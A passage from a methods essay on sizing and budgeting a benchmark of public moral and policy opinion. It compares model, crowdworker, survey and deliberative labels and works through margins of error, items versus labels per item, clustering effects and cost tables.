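The case for model-generated labels is strongest when the task is to predict what most people already think. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate various behaviors are in various settings, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models came closer than between 96% and 99% of participants, even with the models' predictions rounded to whole numbers.

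The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the models tried to predict the average rating while people gave their own opinions. For budgeting, a fairer measure is how many people's ratings a prediction can replace. GPT-4.5 missed the average by 0.68 points on a ten-point scale. Judging by how much the ratings varied, the average of about six people's ratings would be as accurate, and six crowdworker labels cost under a dollar for an item like the chat-history one. A model is still much cheaper, so it would be a sensible choice for labeling a benchmark of 100,000 everyday norms.

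These predictions shared errors too. Three of the four models rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because their ratings didn't account for the hymns and scripture people read there.

Models also do well at recognising moral language. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports that three models typically ranked among the top quarter of human annotators at detecting whether a text appeals to values such as fairness or loyalty. The models missed 19% of such appeals on average, while people missed 53%. A designer could reasonably use a model to sort items by the values they involve, but recognising that the chat-history item is about honesty or autonomy doesn't settle whether the practice is acceptable.

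How closely models match human moral verdicts depends on how much people agree. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short, clear scenarios. Three leading models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of them, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used harder scenarios, 1,618 personal dilemmas from Reddit with an average of 32 human judgments each. Models came close to the human split where nearly everyone agreed. Across all the dilemmas, the best single models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points, and a panel of models reduced this only to 22. On the most divided dilemmas, the errors rose to about 34 points for the single models and 30 for the panel, because the models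 often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

People and models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. In commonsense scenarios, Machidon and colleagues found that the moral principles cited by people and models overlapped less (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those cited by different people (0.42) or different models (0.69). Russo and colleagues found that ten values made up 82% of all the values models mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35%. A benchmark that records only current majorities doesn't need to capture these differences. They matter more for predicting deliberated opinion, because deliberation can change minds by raising considerations people had overlooked. A model that relies on a narrower set of considerations may not predict which ones will persuade people.

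Model-generated labels are therefore a reasonable substitute for survey labels on items where people largely agree. They may also stand in for deliberated verdicts on those items if the benchmark needs only the majority side. Support for an item at 90% would have to fall by 40 points to change the majority, far more than the 15-point rise in support for carbon capture in the climate poll. For divided items, none of these studies gives a reason to expect a model's label to match the deliberated verdict.

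### Testing a substitute

The direct way to check a cheaper label is to collect it for items that already have deliberated verdicts, using the same wording, and compare both the majority side and the percentage in favour. Twenty items are too few, because even if the majorities match on 18 of them, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

The published results may also be in a model's training data, which could let it pass the test from memory. To avoid this problem with Reddit posts, Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite each dilemma and kept only the 7.2% that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. A designer who tests a model on old Deliberative Polls could reword the proposals in the same way, or set aside some new, unpublished verdicts for the test.

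If the substitute passes on lopsided items and fails on close ones, the designer can survey every item first and keep deliberation for those near an even split. With shifts of 10 to 15 points, these would be the items with roughly 35% to 65% in favour. The designer should also send a few randomly chosen lopsided items to deliberation. Otherwise, unexpected reversals among them would go unnoticed, and the deliberated items would not be the random sample that the correction of Dorner and colleagues requires. Including these items lets the designer correct the close and lopsided groups separately and weight each by its share of the benchmark.

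## Working out the benchmark size a budget allows

After choosing a source of labels, a designer has to decide how many items to buy. The calculation starts with the smallest difference the benchmark has to detect, and the budget sets the maximum number of items. Twenty items can be enough to show that a model's answers match the public's more often than a coin toss would, but ranking several similar models may take thousands.

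### The margin on one score

Suppose a model agrees with the reference standard on 80% of the items. If the items are a random sample of the questions the designer could have asked, the 95% margin of error on that score is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

If a model agrees with the labels on a share p of N items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/N). This is the typical distance between the score on one sample of items and the score on all possible items. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so with p at 0.8, the margin is 78.4/√N percentage points.

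| Items (N) | Margin |
|---|---|
| 65 | ±9.7 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Going from 65 items to 1,000 narrows it by about seven points, and adding another 9,000 narrows it by less than two more.

The formula gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow for small benchmarks. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time at N = 100. The formula fails completely when a model agrees on all of 20 items, because the margin is then zero. The Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate, is 84% to 100% in that case. For 52 agreements out of 65, it is 69% to 88%, compared with 70% to 90% from the usual formula. Bowyer and colleagues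 recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. The formula above gives the margin for the wider pool. The margin is narrower for the fixed set because the choice of items adds no uncertainty. Most claims about a model's values concern the wider pool, so they need items that resemble a random draw from it. The 65 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues used came from four polls on subjects the organisers had picked, so ±9.7 points is the best case for a benchmark built on them.

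### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models tend to miss the same items, so if both answer the same set, subtracting their scores item by item removes the variation they share. Only items on which exactly one model agrees with the reference affect the difference. If d is the share of such items among the N items, the margin on the difference is about 1.96 × √(d/N).

Two unrelated models that each agree on 80% of items would differ on 32% of them (0.8 × 0.2, twice). Testing them on the same items would then be no better than testing them on separate sets. If they differ on only 12%, the comparison needs three-eighths as many items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a benchmark needs about

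N = 7.85 × d/δ²

| Gap to detect | Models differ on 32% of items | On 12% | On 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,005 | 377 | 188 |
| 3 points | 2,791 | 1,047 | 523 |
| 2 points | 6,279 | 2,355 | 1,177 |
| 1 point | 25,117 | 9,419 | 4,709 |

In a similar case, Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that detecting a three-point gap between models whose scores are moderately correlated takes 969 items. He concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. With 65 items and models that differ on 12% of them, the gap would have to be about 12 points to be detected, which is possible only if one model scores higher on every item where they differ.

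Published benchmarks have this limit too. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in 12 languages, has 322 test items. Its five best fine-tuned systems differ on an average of 3.6% of items. The largest gap between their scores was 2.8 points, but the test could only resolve a gap of 3.6 points at a strict 1% significance level. Each language has only about 26 items, so the paper doesn't rank systems by language. *Music I Care About* (2026) found by resampling that 75 questions could separate models 12 points apart, 300 could separate models six points apart, and 1,500 could separate models two points apart. Each of those tests used ten random subsets of the stated size, so a single benchmark would probably do worse.

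Some published guidance recommends fewer items because it sets a lower standard. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used results for hundreds of models on large benchmarks to check how often a small subset put two models in the same order as the full set. They counted an ordering as reliable if it was right at least 80% of the time. Ordering similar models reliably often took 250 items. With 25 items, 51% of the comparisons among models of one size were not reliable. An ordering that is right 80% of the time takes only about an eleventh of the items in the table above, but the evaluator can't rule out that the lead in any particular comparison is due to chance.

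The tested models' answers also vary. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each model every question several times reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and very variable answers, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. When another answer from the tested model costs a few cents and another deliberated verdict costs more than $1,000, the budget should go to repeating questions before buying more verdicts.

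### More items or more labels per item

The formulas so far treat the reference answer to each item as certain. In practice it comes from K people, and a designer with a fixed budget of N × K labels has to choose between more items and more people per item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues used simulation to find the fewest labels needed to compare two models reliably, and how to split them between the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K). They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. The simulator generated human answers, answers for one model from the same distribution, and answers for a second model with random noise mixed in. They then checked whether a significance test could distinguish the two models, using budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and values of K from 1 to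 500. On every dataset, at least one metric gave a reliable comparison with 1,000 labels or fewer, and the smallest workable combination almost always had more than 10 ratings per item.

The best K depends heavily on the metric. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) breaks this down for the case where 30% of the second model's answers were noise. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget for two metrics. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with people's, and total variation compares the full split of answers. The number of items is the budget divided by K.

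| Dataset | Accuracy: N × K | K | Items | Total variation: N × K | K | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code (offensive language) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

These budgets look small partly because a flaw as large as 30% noise is easy to detect. Six or eight items may be enough to catch a model that answers at random a third of the time, but they can't represent a society's views on privacy, medicine and war. A designer should therefore treat 1,000 labels as the minimum for a statistical test and set the number of items separately, based on the subjects the benchmark has to cover.

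A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026), corrected a simplification in the first simulator, which treated every answer as coming from a new person. In real datasets the same people rate many items, and a severe rater is severe on all of them. In DICES, for example, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. On one metric, the average distance between the model's split and the human one, the best K was 40 when the simulation drew new raters for each item and 100 when it kept the same raters throughout. The budget stayed at 1,000 labels, so the number of items fell from 25 to ten. The experiment tested no K above 100, so the true optimum could be higher.

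The correction also raised some budgets. Raters of the Toxicity dataset worked on batches of 20 comments, and accounting for the batches increased the budget for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500. Most crowdwork for a value benchmark would also be batched, since giving each worker about 30 items is cheapest. The usual three to five labels per item look inadequate for many purposes. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten are too few for many common metrics.

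Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to find the better of two models on yes-or-no items. They also checked billions of smaller cases numerically and found that one label per item was consistently best.

If each label matches the majority view of the whole population 70% of the time, extra items help more than extra labels per item. With one label per item, errors shrink the measured gap between two models to 40% of its true size (0.7 minus 0.3). The majority of three labels is right 78% of the time, which raises the measured gap to 57% of its true size, or 1.42 times as much. The same money could instead buy three times as many items with one label each, which would cut the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

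Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, and a value benchmark can easily fall under all of them. One is a benchmark that has to report an exact score as well as a ranking. With labels that are right 70% of the time, a model that sides with the majority on 80% of items would score only 62%. Another is a benchmark whose label errors favour the worse model. The proof also requires each label to be right more than half the time. Survey answers don't meet this condition on the chat-history item if the deliberated verdict is the target, since only 35.7% opposed the proposal before deliberating and a majority opposed it afterward.

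The remaining exception is when the items themselves cost money to produce. If writing and checking an item costs an assumed $5 and a crowdworker label costs 14 cents, $1,000 buys 194 items with one label each or 140 items with 15 labels each. If each label is correct 70% of the time, the 140 items distinguish two models as well as about 700 single-label items would. A single label per item makes sense when the designer already has a large stock of items, but when items have to be written, several labels per item make better use of the budget.

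The two lines of research disagree mostly because their aims differ. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers behind *Forest vs Tree*, also advise buying more items when models are scored on matching the majority vote. A benchmark that scores how closely a model reproduces the split in opinion needs many labels per item. With ten labels on an evenly divided item, a model that gave the population's exact split would still appear to be off by 12 points on average. With 100 labels, it would appear to be off by four. Ten labels would be too few to distinguish the 43.7% support for the chat-history proposal before the Meta forum from the 34.0% afterwards.

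### When 80 people count as 33

The earlier margin of about 11 points for 80 deliberated votes treats them as independent, although people at the same table influence one another. The formula for panels of models can correct for this. With m people in each group,

effective number = people / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two members of one group are than two members of different groups. When ρ is 1, all members of a group vote the same way, so the group counts as one person. Miller adjusts for this correlation in the same way when test questions come in related sets.

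In the worked budget, ten groups of eight people discuss the chat-history item. The values of ρ below are assumptions, because ρ depends on the subject, the moderation and how long people spend together.

| Within-group correlation (ρ) | Effective number of the 80 people | Margin on an evenly divided item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | ±11 points |
| 0.05 | 59 | ±13 points |
| 0.1 | 47 | ±14 points |
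| 0.2 | 33 | ±17 points |
| 0.5 | 18 | ±23 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±31 points |

A designer can estimate ρ from a pilot by recording who sat with whom and comparing the spread of votes within groups with the spread between them. The Deliberative Polls put people into groups at random, which matters because friends or neighbours who sat together would have been alike before they started.

Smaller tables are a cheap way to get more effective votes. If ρ is 0.2, 20 tables of four give 50 effective votes from the same 80 people. In the worked budget, this adds $250 for moderators and brings the cost of the item to $2,400. Getting 50 effective votes from tables of eight would take 15 tables and cost $2,825. With automated moderation, the smaller tables cost nothing extra. But four people hear fewer views than eight, and one persuasive member sways a larger share of the table, so ρ may rise as tables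 shrink.

Items can be related in the same way. The 65 proposals of Hewitt and colleagues fall into 12 topics, and a model that departs from the public on one proposal about chatbots may well do so on another. If the correlation within topics were 0.2, the 65 proposals would count as only about 35 independent ones, and the margin would grow from ±9.7 points to ±13. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that treats questions as independent.

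This weakens the case for letting items share a briefing. At Involve's prices, an unrelated item with its own $2,000 briefing costs $4,570, while ten items that share one briefing cost $2,770 each. If the correlation among the ten is 0.2, they count as 3.6 independent items, at about $7,750 each. Sharing saves money only if the correlation is below about 0.07. A designer who mainly wants to measure opinion on one subject, such as privacy, can ignore this, because the items are meant to be related.

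### What each budget buys

The number of affordable items is the budget minus fixed costs, divided by the marginal cost of an item. The table uses prices from the earlier sections, with $5 per item added for writing and checking. Fixed costs are $50,000 for deliberation and $5,000 for everything else. The three prices for each method are as follows:

- moderated deliberation with 80 people: the worked budget, Involve's prices, and the upper end of the $3,000 to $5,000 allowance for meetings in person
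- online deliberation with 80 people and automated moderation: ten minutes per item, half an hour at Involve's prices, and half an hour at the worked budget's
- survey with 1,000 answers: YouGov with a shared scale, NORC with a shared scale and two surveys, and NORC with a separate question for every item
- crowdwork with 100 labels: Connect, Prolific, and Prolific with 56% of answers discarded
- model-generated labels: one short answer from Claude Fable 5.2, one answer with reasoning from the same model, and 150 answers with reasoning split equally among that model, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon

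Each cell gives the number of items, with the margin on an 80% score in brackets. Numbers above 1,000 are rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Method | Cost of one more item | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated deliberation, low | $1,655 | 0 | 30 (±14.3) | 574 (±3.3) |
| Middle | $2,375 | 0 | 21 (±17.1) | 400 (±3.9) |
| High | $4,505 | 0 | 11 (±23.6) | 210 (±5.4) |
| Online deliberation, low | $675 | 0 | 74 (±9.1) | 1,400 (±2.1) |
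| Middle | $1,155 | 0 | 43 (±12.0) | 822 (±2.7) |
| High | $1,405 | 0 | 35 (±13.3) | 676 (±3.0) |
| Survey, low | $178 | 28 (±14.8) | 533 (±3.4) | 5,600 (±1.0) |
| Middle | $235 | 21 (±17.1) | 404 (±3.9) | 4,200 (±1.2) |
| High | $773 | 6 (±32.0) | 122 (±7.1) | 1,300 (±2.2) |
| Crowdwork, low | $16.20 | 308 (±4.5) | 5,900 (±1.0) | 61,400 (±0.3) |
| Middle | $19.34 | 258 (±4.9) | 4,900 (±1.1) | 51,400 (±0.3) |
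| High | $35.37 | 141 (±6.6) | 2,700 (±1.5) | 28,100 (±0.5) |
| Model, low | $5.00 | 999 (±2.5) | 19,000 (±0.6) | 198,900 (±0.2) |
| Middle | $5.08 | 983 (±2.5) | 18,700 (±0.6) | 195,800 (±0.2) |
| High | $14.79 | 338 (±4.3) | 6,400 (±1.0) | 67,300 (±0.3) |

Each margin describes agreement with that method's own labels, so it leaves out any gap between those labels and deliberated opinion.

At middle prices, moderated deliberation costs about ten times as much as a survey of the same size. A $10,000 budget buys no deliberated verdicts because the fixed costs alone are $50,000. If an earlier project had already paid for the design and governance, $10,000 would buy four moderated verdicts or eight online ones. A $100,000 budget buys 20 to 40 deliberated items at middle prices, too few to rank models unless they are very different.

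The table can also be read in reverse, from a target margin of error to the budget needed. A margin of ±5 points on an 80% score takes 246 items. At middle prices, labelling them costs about $634,000 with moderated deliberation, $334,000 with online deliberation, $63,000 with a survey, $9,800 with crowdworkers and $6,300 with a model.

A few thousand dollars per item is high but has precedent. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed at an estimated cost of about $2 million. That is about $3,900 per contract, more than a moderated verdict costs at Involve's prices.

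With $100,000 at the middle price, an organiser could get 37 moderated verdicts instead of 21 by using five groups per item rather than ten. Each verdict would be less reliable. If the public would divide 60 to 40 after deliberating and ρ is 0.2, the chance of recording the wrong majority rises from about 12% to 20%. The extra items roughly make up for this when the benchmark is used to rank models, and they let it cover more subjects. Even ten groups per item are too few to measure how opinion divides.

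The largest figures are the least realistic. A million dollars would pay for 400 moderated verdicts only if fixed costs stayed at $50,000 for 4,000 participants. If those costs doubled, it would pay for 21 fewer. Nearly all the cost of a cheap model label comes from writing the item. A designer who also has a model write the items, as Romero and colleagues did, can get far more than 200,000, but would struggle to have people check them.

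### A deliberated set beside a cheap one

A mixed design labels a large set of items cheaply and sends a random sample of them to deliberation. With $250,000 and middle prices, a designer could spend it as follows:

- fixed costs of both methods: $55,000
- 1,000 items with 100 crowdworker labels each: $19,340
- online deliberation on 152 of those items, at $1,150 each: $174,800

The total is $249,140. The comparison below shows what the same budget buys with only one method. For the mixed design, the comparison assumes that the designer uses the deliberated verdicts to correct the cheap scores, and that crowdworker labels are about as informative as those from the weakest judge in the previous section's table.

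| Design | Deliberated items | Crowdworker items | Margin on agreement with deliberated verdicts | Margin on agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation only | 173 | 0 | ±6.0 points | Not measured |
| Mixed | 152 | 1,000 | ±5.9 points | ±2.5 points |
| Crowdwork only | 0 | 12,700 | Not measured | ±0.7 points |

The mixed design uses 21 fewer deliberated verdicts without losing precision, because the correction makes up for them. It can't do much better, because there is a limit to what cheap labels can save. The main gain is the second score, which lets the designer report, for example, that a model's answers match the deliberated public's verdicts on 80% of items, give or take six points, and crowdworkers' labels on 84%, give or take about two.

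The 152 items with both labels can also be used to estimate how often crowdworkers agree with the deliberated majority. If they agree on 80% of these items, the true rate is probably between about 73% and 86%. This estimate would help anyone deciding whether crowdwork is good enough for a similar benchmark.

The other 848 items have no deliberated verdicts, so publishing their crowdworker labels as considered opinion would be misleading. The design also gives imprecise results for single subjects. If the items cover ten subjects equally, each subject has about 15 deliberated verdicts and a margin of about ±20 points. A designer who needs results by subject would do better to cover fewer subjects.

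*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) offers a loose parallel from research on training models. It priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents. Weak labels alone worked best for budgets up to $64, a mix for budgets between $256 and $1,024, and good labels alone for larger budgets. The advice for the smallest budgets does not carry over to benchmarks. Although a model can learn something useful from many imperfect examples, even a low-budget benchmark needs some deliberated verdicts to support a claim about deliberated opinion.

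### Signs of a badly sized benchmark

A missing margin of error is easy to spot, but a published margin may also be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a published margin of ±5 points should be ±10.

Counting votes as items is one way to get a margin of error that is too small. In the table of budgets, $100,000 buys 21 moderated verdicts with 80 votes each, or 1,680 votes in all. Putting 1,680 into the formula gives a margin of ±1.9 points, but the correct margin for 21 items is ±17 points. A reader can check for this mistake by recalculating the margin from the number of items.

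Scores for subgroups need the same check. A 65-item benchmark may give a usable overall score, but if it covers 12 topics, each topic has about five items and its score has a margin of about ±35 points. A chart showing a model as strong on energy and weak on privacy would then mostly reflect noise.

Some benchmarks are too small to support a claim that two models perform equally, because they could miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of whether shrinking a model changes its performance, estimates that showing two versions to be equal within two points typically takes about 1,855 items, and within one point about 7,420.

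A benchmark can have the right number of items but the wrong number of labels per item. Three labels per item are too few to measure how opinion divides, because the only possible shares are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. If the benchmark uses only the majority side, 1,000 answers per item are more than it needs, since 100 would identify that side for all but the closest items.

A benchmark can also be too large. A budget of $1 million pays for crowdworker labels on 51,400 items, which gives a margin of error of ±0.3 points. Cutting the set to 10,000 items would widen the margin to ±0.8 points and free about $800,000, enough for online deliberation on about 650 of the remaining items.
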